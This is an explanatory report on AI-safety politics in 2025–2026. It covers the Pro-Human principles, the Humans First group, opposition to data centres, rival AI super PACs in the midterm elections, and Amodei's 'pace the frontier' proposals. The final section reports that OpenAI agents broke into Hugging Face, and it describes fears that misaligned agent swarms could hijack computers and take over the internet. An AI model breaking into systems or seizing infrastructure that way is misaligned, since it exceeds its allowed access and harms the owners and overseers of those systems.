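The treatment of transhumanism is the most delicate. The preamble condemns "an influential fringe" that favours "altering or replacing humanity itself". Transhumanists want people to be free to alter themselves, so this comes close to condemning Yudkowsky as well as Verdon. But none of the 33 principles would forbid brain implants, genetic enhancement or treatments for ageing, and one bars AI from severely limiting "humanity's future options". Transhumanists can sign if they read "altering" as changes that people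 have not chosen.

The Future of Life Institute also paid for a poll, *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026). Of 1,004 likely voters, 80% preferred human control with strong oversight, 10% preferred fast and lightly regulated AI, and 10% were unsure. Respondents chose between opposing statements, and few people will reject "humans in charge" when supporting it requires no sacrifice. The poll is therefore better evidence that the principles are popular than that voters would give up anything for them.

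### Humans First and its two wings

Humans First tried to turn this agreement into a movement with members and local meetings. Allen was using the phrase "humans first" by May 2025. That summer, he says, he began discussing a new group with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First in California, and the center gave it a startup loan.

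It began with separate wings for the political right and left. Amy Kremer, an early organiser of the conservative Tea Party movement, led the right wing. She had helped to obtain the permit for the Trump rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organised events for Kamala Harris, led the left wing. Another organiser, Jeremy Ornstein, came from the Sunrise Movement, a youth campaign on climate change.

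Humans First held nine town halls in March 2026, beginning in Florida. At one in a Manhattan church, attended by about 50 to 75 people, the organisers promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse "Big AI" money. Spitfire News reports that the pledge covered 11 companies, including OpenAI, Palantir and X, and anyone who had invested more than $150 million in them. It also covered Anthropic, the laboratory closest to the AI risk community.

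The group's main cause in Florida was Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed "AI Bill of Rights", which would stop children from opening accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's consent. The state senate passed it, but the speaker of the house refused to hold a vote, so Kremer led supporters to his office to demand one. Some opponents feared that companies would have to check everybody's age and would build databases linking people's identities to what they do online. Allen dismissed this objection. In Manhattan, nearly everyone raised a hand when the organisers asked who was worried about mass surveillance, but they barely mentioned the Florida bill.

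The experiment with two wings lasted about a month. In April Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives", with Kremer in charge. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right differ even in vocabulary. She also told Transformer that conservatives would not trust leaders with official ties to people who had wanted Harris to win. McCoy worked on turning the left wing into a separate group before leaving. Allen left because he wanted to stay out of party politics. Another organisation, Humans in Control (2026), still works across parties and hopes to make AI safeguards a serious issue in the 2028 election. Its main goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

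The new Humans First kept the Center for AI Safety's concern with dangerous models and added nationalist causes. In May it organised a letter from more than 60 Trump allies asking him to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous models (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). This rule would be stricter than anything in SB 1047. In October the group published an "America First" platform that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, 2026).

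### Is Humans First astroturf?

In March 2026 the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel accused effective altruists of "astroturfing", or making a campaign with wealthy backers look like a spontaneous public movement. His article in The Dossier, *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, argued that they knew conservatives distrusted them, so they hired conservatives to sell an old programme of regulation, which he regards as censorship. David Sacks, still at the White House, shared the article in a post that drew more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Musk called it "troubling".

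Schachtel is right about where the group came from. Two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated it, and the center had received more than $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Its staff asked others in the field who could lead the conservative half, and that is how they found Kremer. This summer she told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid its loan, and she would not disclose the amount. The group didn't answer a question about its other funders. (Transformer has the same main funder that the center had.)

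The evidence that its supporters are fake is much weaker. Allen had campaigned against transhumanism for years before he met anyone from the center. Organisers disclosed the loan when reporters asked. Kremer denied taking money from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, and said that Moskovitz had not funded the center for several years. One critic claimed, apparently wrongly, that Humans First had posted AI-generated pictures of protesters. The Daily Wire attacked the group in June for having organisers from the left and for retreating from "America First" to nonpartisanship, but the group had moved in the opposite direction two months earlier.

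A protest in New Jersey on 18 July shows how hard it is to measure the group's support. Humans First had announced a national day of action against data centres, with rallies in at least 13 places, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). In Kenilworth, more than 30 people stood in heavy rain and wildfire smoke to oppose a local project. They were genuine opponents of the project, and some had been fighting it at council meetings. But few of them knew more about Humans First than its name, and a local organiser learned that day about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally. The protest therefore doesn't prove that the group is astroturf, but the protesters can't be counted as its followers.

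Outside funders can help people organise around a worry they already have, but they can also choose which of those worries get a campaign, such as a bus tour. Until Humans First publishes its accounts, nobody outside the group can tell how much funders are influencing that choice.

### Data-centre opponents, Sanders and the Pope

Most opponents of data centres want to stop or delay a particular building, or at least to learn how much water and power it will use, a much more limited aim than banning superintelligence. *The People VS. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes a meeting of nearly 200 of them, Republicans and Democrats, at a church in Richmond, Virginia, in February 2026. City councils in Tulsa and Oklahoma City temporarily banned new AI data centres. Unicorn Riot's *Trump’s AI National Policy Framework* reports that companies delayed or cancelled nearly half of the AI data centres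 planned nationwide for 2026, partly because of supply shortages. In November 2026 some communities voted directly on data centres.

Safety advocates gain from this only if the delays together slow the development of more dangerous models. A company that can't build in Tulsa may build in Texas or the Gulf, and a new data centre may only run today's chatbots. Even Humans First's *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked* opposes a national moratorium and asks for local control. It lists seven dangers of AI, with mass surveillance first and existential risk last.

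Bernie Sanders's early arguments about AI were about work. In the spring of 2026 he said that America should pay teachers properly and not replace them with robots (The Nation, 2026). By September he was also asking for most of what Yudkowsky wants. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," he told the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would do both.

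Bannon spoke at the same event and also called for a slowdown, but he wanted Trump to impose it by executive action because Congress would take too long. He also wanted the United States to cut China off from American chips. A treaty would need China's agreement, and Xi might refuse to talk while the chips were blocked, or he might agree in order to get them back. Sanders and Bannon could each argue that his approach would help the other's succeed, but they would have to choose which to try first.

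Pope Leo XIV, who wants to protect human dignity and responsibility, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. Ekō's petition for the declaration, *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), links to an article about the encyclical. In October, he told AI scientists that giving machines rights or legal personhood could obscure the responsibility of the people behind them, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He wanted humans to oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, and called for institutions, especially international ones, to put ethical principles into practice. He and the declaration's signatories both oppose legal personhood for AI. His objection would apply even to an AI that worked perfectly, so it doesn't depend on sharing their fear of extinction.

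### Transhumanists who side with e/acc

Other transhumanists preferred the accelerationists. Giulio Prisco, an Italian writer who joined the Extropians in the 1990s, welcomed the new movement in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023). It gave him "similar vibes", and he liked its libertarian politics and its impatience to develop AI and settle space. He could find no reason not to call himself an e/acc, but wrote only "Perhaps I will".

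Prisco agreed with the movement's founders that intelligence must eventually leave biology behind to spread through the universe, but he wanted humans to expand into the solar system this century. The founders contrasted e/acc with transhumanism on this point. Some of them, including Verdon, preferred to be "post-humanists".

Transhumanists traditionally wanted to improve people who already exist. A person who takes an anti-ageing drug or copies her mind into a computer hopes to survive, but someone who welcomes machine successors can accept a future without herself or any other humans. Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) recounts an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should prepare for machine successors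 rather than resist them.

People who disagree about transhumanism can therefore agree about machine succession. Yudkowsky and Allen disagree about whether people should change themselves, but both oppose an AI company replacing humans. Prisco and Sutton are both comfortable with intelligence no longer being biological, although Prisco hopes that people will make that transition themselves.

Yudkowsky and Allen can put off their disagreement as long as superintelligence has not been banned. If governments did ban it, the allies would have to decide how to use the extra time. Yudkowsky would want to enhance human intelligence, and Hawley and Allen would be among the first to oppose that. The two sides also view the delay itself differently. A transhumanist who expects a friendly superintelligence to cure ageing thinks that many people will die because of the delay, whereas Bannon sees the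 hope of escaping death as part of what is wrong with the project.

| Demand | What the allies share | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | No one should build it before scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it | Transhumanists hope to lift the ban one day, while many religious opponents do not. Sanders wants a treaty with China, and Bannon wants to cut off its chips |
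| Age checks | Companies should not exploit children's attachment to chatbots | Humans First backed a Florida bill that would probably require checks, which privacy campaigners see as surveillance of everyone |
| Open models | A few companies should not control AI | The Pro-Human AI Coalition, co-founded by the Future of Life Institute's Anthony Aguirre, wants systems that are "safe, open, and fair", but nobody can switch off every copy of a model that people have downloaded |
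| Life extension | AI tools should improve medicine | Yudkowsky wants people to live indefinitely, while Hawley and Bannon condemn the attempt to overcome death |

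## August 2025 to November 2026: rival AI campaign funds and the midterm elections

In March 2026, Humans First asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies. Two campaign networks funded largely by the industry were already preparing for the November congressional elections. Leading the Future wanted light regulation, while Public First wanted more safeguards, and each helped candidates of both parties. Both worked through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with the candidates they help.

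### How the networks are built

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investor Ron Conway and others. Gage lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, and $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna. The network wants one federal AI law that overrides state laws. It passes money to two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that each had received about $20 million.

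Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) traces this approach to the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a super PAC called Fairshake built up a huge fund, spent heavily against a few candidates who wanted strict rules for crypto, and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. It attacked very few members of Congress, but the rest could see what might happen to them, and a fund that frightens legislators enough can get its way without spending most of its money.

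Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. Anthropic has given $40 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit funds the super PACs Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. The law doesn't require this kind of nonprofit to disclose its donors, but Anthropic announced its own support. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. This condition may make little difference, because a gift that covers a group's other costs frees the rest of its money for campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to one of the network's super PACs, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

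Public First had allies with their own money. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, backed a group called You Can Push Back. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded another, Dream NYC.

Campaign Legal Center treats the two networks as parts of a single influence operation, because a handful of companies and investors fund both and would be subject to the laws they are trying to shape. The complaint about money in politics is fair, but it obscures how much the two networks disagree about those laws.

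Two smaller groups wanted voters to hold AI money against anyone who took it. Guardrails Alliance gets its funding from AI workers and from teachers' and professors' unions. Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Gage classes both as populist.

### Ads that leave out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found the same donors paying for opposite messages. In Utah, Think Big told voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also supported both a Republican, Carlos De La Cruz, and a Democrat, Colin Allred, in Texas, with ads that differed in their attitude to Trump. None of these ads mentioned AI.

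*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two big networks together spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on ads that mostly avoided AI. This makes sense for the donors, who want a grateful legislator more than a persuaded public, since an ad about immigration or Trump may win more votes. But the results of these races are poor evidence of what voters think about AI, so the winners can't claim that voters endorsed the donors' views on it.

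The populist groups ran ads about AI itself. Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million against the Republican senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). It then spent $4 million on ads in four close House races (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). Guardrails Alliance targeted both Republicans and Democrats.

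Some of Leading the Future's spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A super PAC must report whom it pays, but if it pays a new company that passes the money on, the public may see only the company's name. A campaign-finance watchdog alleges that this arrangement breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't answer The Intercept's request for comment.

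### The Alex Bores primary

The networks' largest fight was over the congressional seat for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state Assembly member and former computer engineer who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for the seat. The Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 would in practice decide the winner.

Leading the Future set out to beat Bores and had spent $7.6 million against him by mid-June, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The network said that it supported regulating AI but that Congress should take the lead. Bores warned that the attacks would deter other legislators from trying to regulate the industry. He had once worked for the data company Palantir and said he left over its work on immigration enforcement. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir.

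Groups partly funded by Anthropic backed Bores with more than $10 million, and Larsen pledged another $3.5 million. Sledge puts the two networks' final total for and against Bores at $21.3 million, or 42% of their primary spending that year. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports about $15 million for him and more than $8.1 million against, or roughly $23 million. The higher figure may include spending by allied groups such as Larsen's.

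Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. Leading the Future had kept Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, out of Congress while spending much less than his supporters, but it did not gain an ally. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and in the autumn he called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, called the outcome "hardly a win" for the network. Bores himself thought the spending had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue, he told The Intercept.

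Both of those judgements come from people who wanted Leading the Future to fail. The main funder of Transformer, where Hashim and Irwin write, also funds AI safety work. Leading the Future's supporters can reply that the network wanted to make an example of Bores. A state legislator considering a similar bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of attack ads, and won't take much comfort from losing to someone with similar views. But the legislator also knows that the other side may spend even more in defence. Bores's defeat doesn't show that the attacks decided the race, since the field was crowded and his side had more money.

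The race also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. The group received no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and an aide to Conway said that Conway regretted donating. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

### The November results

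On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. The table uses Gage's account of how each group did. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative pro-AI group allied with Leading the Future.

| Group | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed both parties, mostly in safe seats | Won its safe seats, but lost the Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina |
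| Alliance for a Better Future | Backed Republicans for the Senate | Lost in Maine, Michigan and Iowa |
| Public First | Backed both parties | Its Democrats won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California; its Republicans lost in Alabama, Florida and two Texas seats, but won in Nebraska |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed Republicans | All six targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed candidates of both parties | All five targets lost |

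Leading the Future's most expensive race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." In Michigan the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, who wanted to ban superintelligence, won the Senate seat.

Overall win rates for these groups can mislead. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how crypto super PACs spread modest sums across races that their candidates were almost certain to win, which rewards allies and improves the record. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money, about $10 million, on safe seats. Not all of that money went to opponents of regulation. The network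 spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

Which races were competitive is also debatable. Gage counts three for Leading the Future, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina. The network lost all of them by either count, but one or three defeats is a small sample, and Democrats were winning that year in states that had seemed out of reach.

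*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers a larger sample. The day after the vote, the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. But most of the losing money went to the crypto industry's attempt to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate from Ohio, so the $74.7 million figure is weak evidence about AI money.

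### What the totals count

Published totals for the campaign range from about $50 million to $250 million, mainly because they measure different things.

| Figure | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Spending on primaries by Leading the Future and Public First |
| $72.3 million | Gage | Spending for and against candidates that AI super PACs had reported to the Federal Election Commission by 6 November |
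| $79 million | Stan | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats, from White's tracker |
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits, including money not yet spent |
| $250 million | White | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together |

White attributes about $170 million of the last figure to crypto. That leaves roughly $80 million for AI, which fits the $79 million from the same tracker. The gap between $72.3 million and $79 million comes partly from different trackers. For South Carolina alone, Transformer's tracker showed $3.2 million on the federal record, while press reports gave $4.8 million.

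Adding up a network's payments can also count the same money twice. When Leading the Future sends $20 million to Think Big, and Think Big spends it on ads, both committees report a $20 million payment, so the total comes to $40 million even though only $20 million was spent on ads.

Leading the Future's accounts are harder to follow. Koltai found that the network had received $125 million, and Stan reports that it had just over $20 million left. That would mean it spent about $100 million, but its reported spending for and against candidates was only about $28 million. Staff, research and policy ads could explain part of the difference, and the published figures may not cover the same committees. The payments to Delaware companies make this harder to check.

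Of the $72.3 million, $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups. The winning side therefore spent more, and much of its money came from Anthropic, so describing the midterms as a defeat for AI money is incomplete.

### Did the money change any results?

The populists' 11 defeated targets look impressive, but Husted was on both groups' lists, so there were only ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Suppose each Republican had a 90% chance of losing without any of these ads. If the races were independent, the chance that all nine would lose is

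0.9⁹ = 0.39, or 39%.

If the ads raised each candidate's chance of losing to 92%, the chance of a clean sweep would be 0.92⁹, or 47%. A sweep is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with this effect as without it. Races also tend to move together in a wave election, which makes a sweep by luck even more likely. The 90% is only an assumption, but the groups chose several of their targets in October, when polls could already show which Republicans were in trouble.

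The defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, is harder to explain this way because he is a Democrat, and a good year for his party shouldn't have hurt him. His loss is some evidence for the populists' view, though one incumbent can lose for many reasons.

Public First's results provide a better comparison because the same network, with the same views on AI, backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won, but most of its Republicans lost. The usual alliances were reversed in Florida's 25th District, where Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. In these races, the candidate's party predicted the result much better than the network that paid for the ads. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and one of Public First's most prominent winners, ran in San Francisco, which would have sent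 a Democrat to Congress anyway.

A proper test would compare the populists' targets with similar Republicans whom they left alone, but many of those Republicans also faced ads about AI. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about technology companies, at an estimated cost of $60 million. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies, so it has a reason to count generously. Even if the true number were much lower, it would be hard to find a comparison group of races without such ads.

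The AI super PACs' share of the campaign was also small. Koltai reports that political advertising for the midterms passed $11 billion, and $72.3 million is less than 1% of that. A small sum can still matter in a cheap House race or a primary with few voters. But in the Ohio Senate race, the crypto industry alone spent $64 million against Brown, while Tomorrow Together had $2.5 million for its Senate ads in Ohio and Kansas combined. Brown won, but Tomorrow Together probably deserves little of the credit.

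### What voters said about AI

The best evidence that AI mattered is NBC's exit poll, in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Before the election, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) had collected polls that seem to show the opposite. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the country.

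The three results can all be right because the polls asked different questions. Someone can call five issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. A lifelong Democrat who is angry about a data centre could call AI a major factor without having considered voting Republican, so the 56% figure doesn't show how many votes AI changed. The other polls can't show that either, because an issue that nobody ranks first may still settle an undecided voter's choice.

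People can be very afraid of something and still vote on other matters. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a small group of intense voters can be enough, as with abortion or guns. In a House race with 300,000 votes, 0.5% is 1,500 people. If all of them switched sides because of AI, the margin would move by 3,000 votes, or one percentage point. That would decide a very close race, but many of them would have voted the same way anyway.

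Campaigns acted as though talking about AI won votes. In nearly half of the key House races, the Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its "redbox", a public note on a website used to tell friendly super PACs what to say without contacting them. One ad in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Most ads instead attacked Republicans for tax breaks for data centres or for favours to rich donors. Tech Oversight argues that more than 130 campaigns would not have paid for such ads unless their own polling supported them. That is reasonable evidence that the ads tested well, though ads about electricity bills may have done so because voters care about their bills rather than about AI.

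*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that anger over data centres contributed to the Democrats' victories, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also partly credits voters' anxiety about AI. Hashim thinks AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) brings these views closer by arguing that AI touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. The polls fit that account best. AI probably helped Democrats make an argument that was already working, but it is hard to name a seat in Congress that they would have lost without it.

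### The data-centre measures

Voters went against the data centre industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, with almost 20 of the measures in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes are better evidence of voters' views on data centres than the congressional results are, because people were voting on the buildings themselves and not on a candidate with a party label.

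These measures still don't amount to a national vote on AI. Measures reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the 41 places are not typical of the country. People may also object to a data centre's noise or its water and power use while using the chatbots that run inside it. But opposition extends beyond those places. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their own area.

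Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If they do, people who were mostly worried about their own towns may slow AI more than the AI risk community's campaign money did.

### What the losers concluded

Before the vote, industry-backed groups argued that people did not dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups would claim credit for victories they had not caused. The results support much of this argument. The argument also gives Leading the Future an excuse for its own defeats, since its three losing candidates were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The network said that "2028 will show who actually cares" and that it was committed to several election cycles.

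This defence is more convincing for November than for the network's overall strategy. Leading the Future had hoped to frighten legislators as Fairshake had, which required a reputation for winning. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs now. Hashim and Irwin blame the network's partisan moves, which put off Democratic donors, and its support for overriding state laws without a federal standard to replace them. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data-centre boom. Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

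Some Republicans wanted their party to change its position. Sean Spicer (2026), Trump's first press secretary, urged it in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* to write Trump's voluntary accord with AI companies into law before 2028. Others had begun to adapt during the campaign. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their own links to data centres, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

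Republican voters give them a reason to try. In the September poll, 17% of Trump voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, the same share as among Harris voters. But most of the Republicans Public First supported also lost, so the midterms don't show that a tougher position on AI would have helped the others win.

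## September to December 2026: lab chiefs ask for a slower pace and Washington shifts

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" in an irresponsible race to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. The posts drew 100 million views within two days, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

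Anthropic's leaders barely disputed the charge. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%, though accounts differ on whether he meant by the end of the decade or within ten years. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", as quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

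In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already made a more limited request in a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Amodei signed that letter too.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable but no better aligned agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

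His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need the government's help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
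3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The 2023 pause letter would have stopped all training above a certain level for six months. Under Amodei's plan, companies keep training but take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders confirm that they have done so. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Belrose made a similar argument at the time. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

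The essay did not define the right pace. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht asks whether the standard would be a model's capabilities, the computing power a company uses, or how it divides its resources between selling current models and developing new ones. Until companies settle on a standard, any of them can claim to be pacing itself while doing what it had already planned.

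### How long could American companies slow down?

On China, Amodei said a slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over those in authoritarian countries. In a longer slowdown, he argued, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps gain military dominance.

This is a tight limit. Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *f* of their present speed, while Chinese companies continue at the speed the Americans used to go. The lead lasts for

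*t* = *L* ÷ (1 − *f*)

months. With a lead of eight months, the Americans could work at half speed for 16 months. They would make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so they would have gained eight months for safety work. At three-quarters speed they could continue for 32 months and make 24 months' worth of progress, which again gains them eight. However gently they brake, they can't gain more time than the lead they started with.

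Amodei hoped for a year or two, so he also wanted to lengthen the lead. He proposed ending sales to China of AI chips and the equipment to make them, cracking down on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), and improving security at American labs. The calculation may be too pessimistic, since Chinese companies that learn from American models would also slow down if those models improved more slowly.

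In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), the journalist Alex Shultz accused Amodei of inflaming relations with China, the country whose cooperation mattered most, and of implying without evidence that people there didn't care about alignment. China's foreign ministry called the appeal "fearmongering". Scott Singer thought Beijing might change its mind if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, which is roughly what a slowdown limited by America's lead would do. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that restrains both countries.

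### Who agreed and who objected

By that evening Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all agreed in public, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella soon did too, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic" of recent discussions at OpenAI and promised evaluators the same access. They agreed in general terms, but three days after the essay Leicht had heard little from the rest of the industry about the details.

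David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, said the companies were free to slow down but should not ask for new rules in return. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear was "becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline companies. Liability works well for harms that a company can pay for, but badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and not at all if nobody is left to sue.

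Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI labs use, had argued for speed two days before the essay appeared. He had an obvious interest in that, though Amodei had one too. Not every accelerationist agreed. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) adapted a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." The investor Chamath Palihapitiya feared for open source. Open models are hard to reconcile with a limit on pace because developers can't recall them.

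Other critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. Bernie Sanders still wanted a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer and a critic of the labs, questioned whether the evaluators would be independent. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) developed the same objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks accept supervisors only because the government makes them. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, and argued that if they earn a fifth of what the company's employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

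Anthropic's own arrangement provides some evidence on this. In October it announced that six METR staff would have such access, and that it could ask for narrow redactions but not veto their reports. In November a METR review found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic can also still end the arrangement, whereas a government supervisor could stay even if the company disliked the report.

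### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. He repeated that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable".

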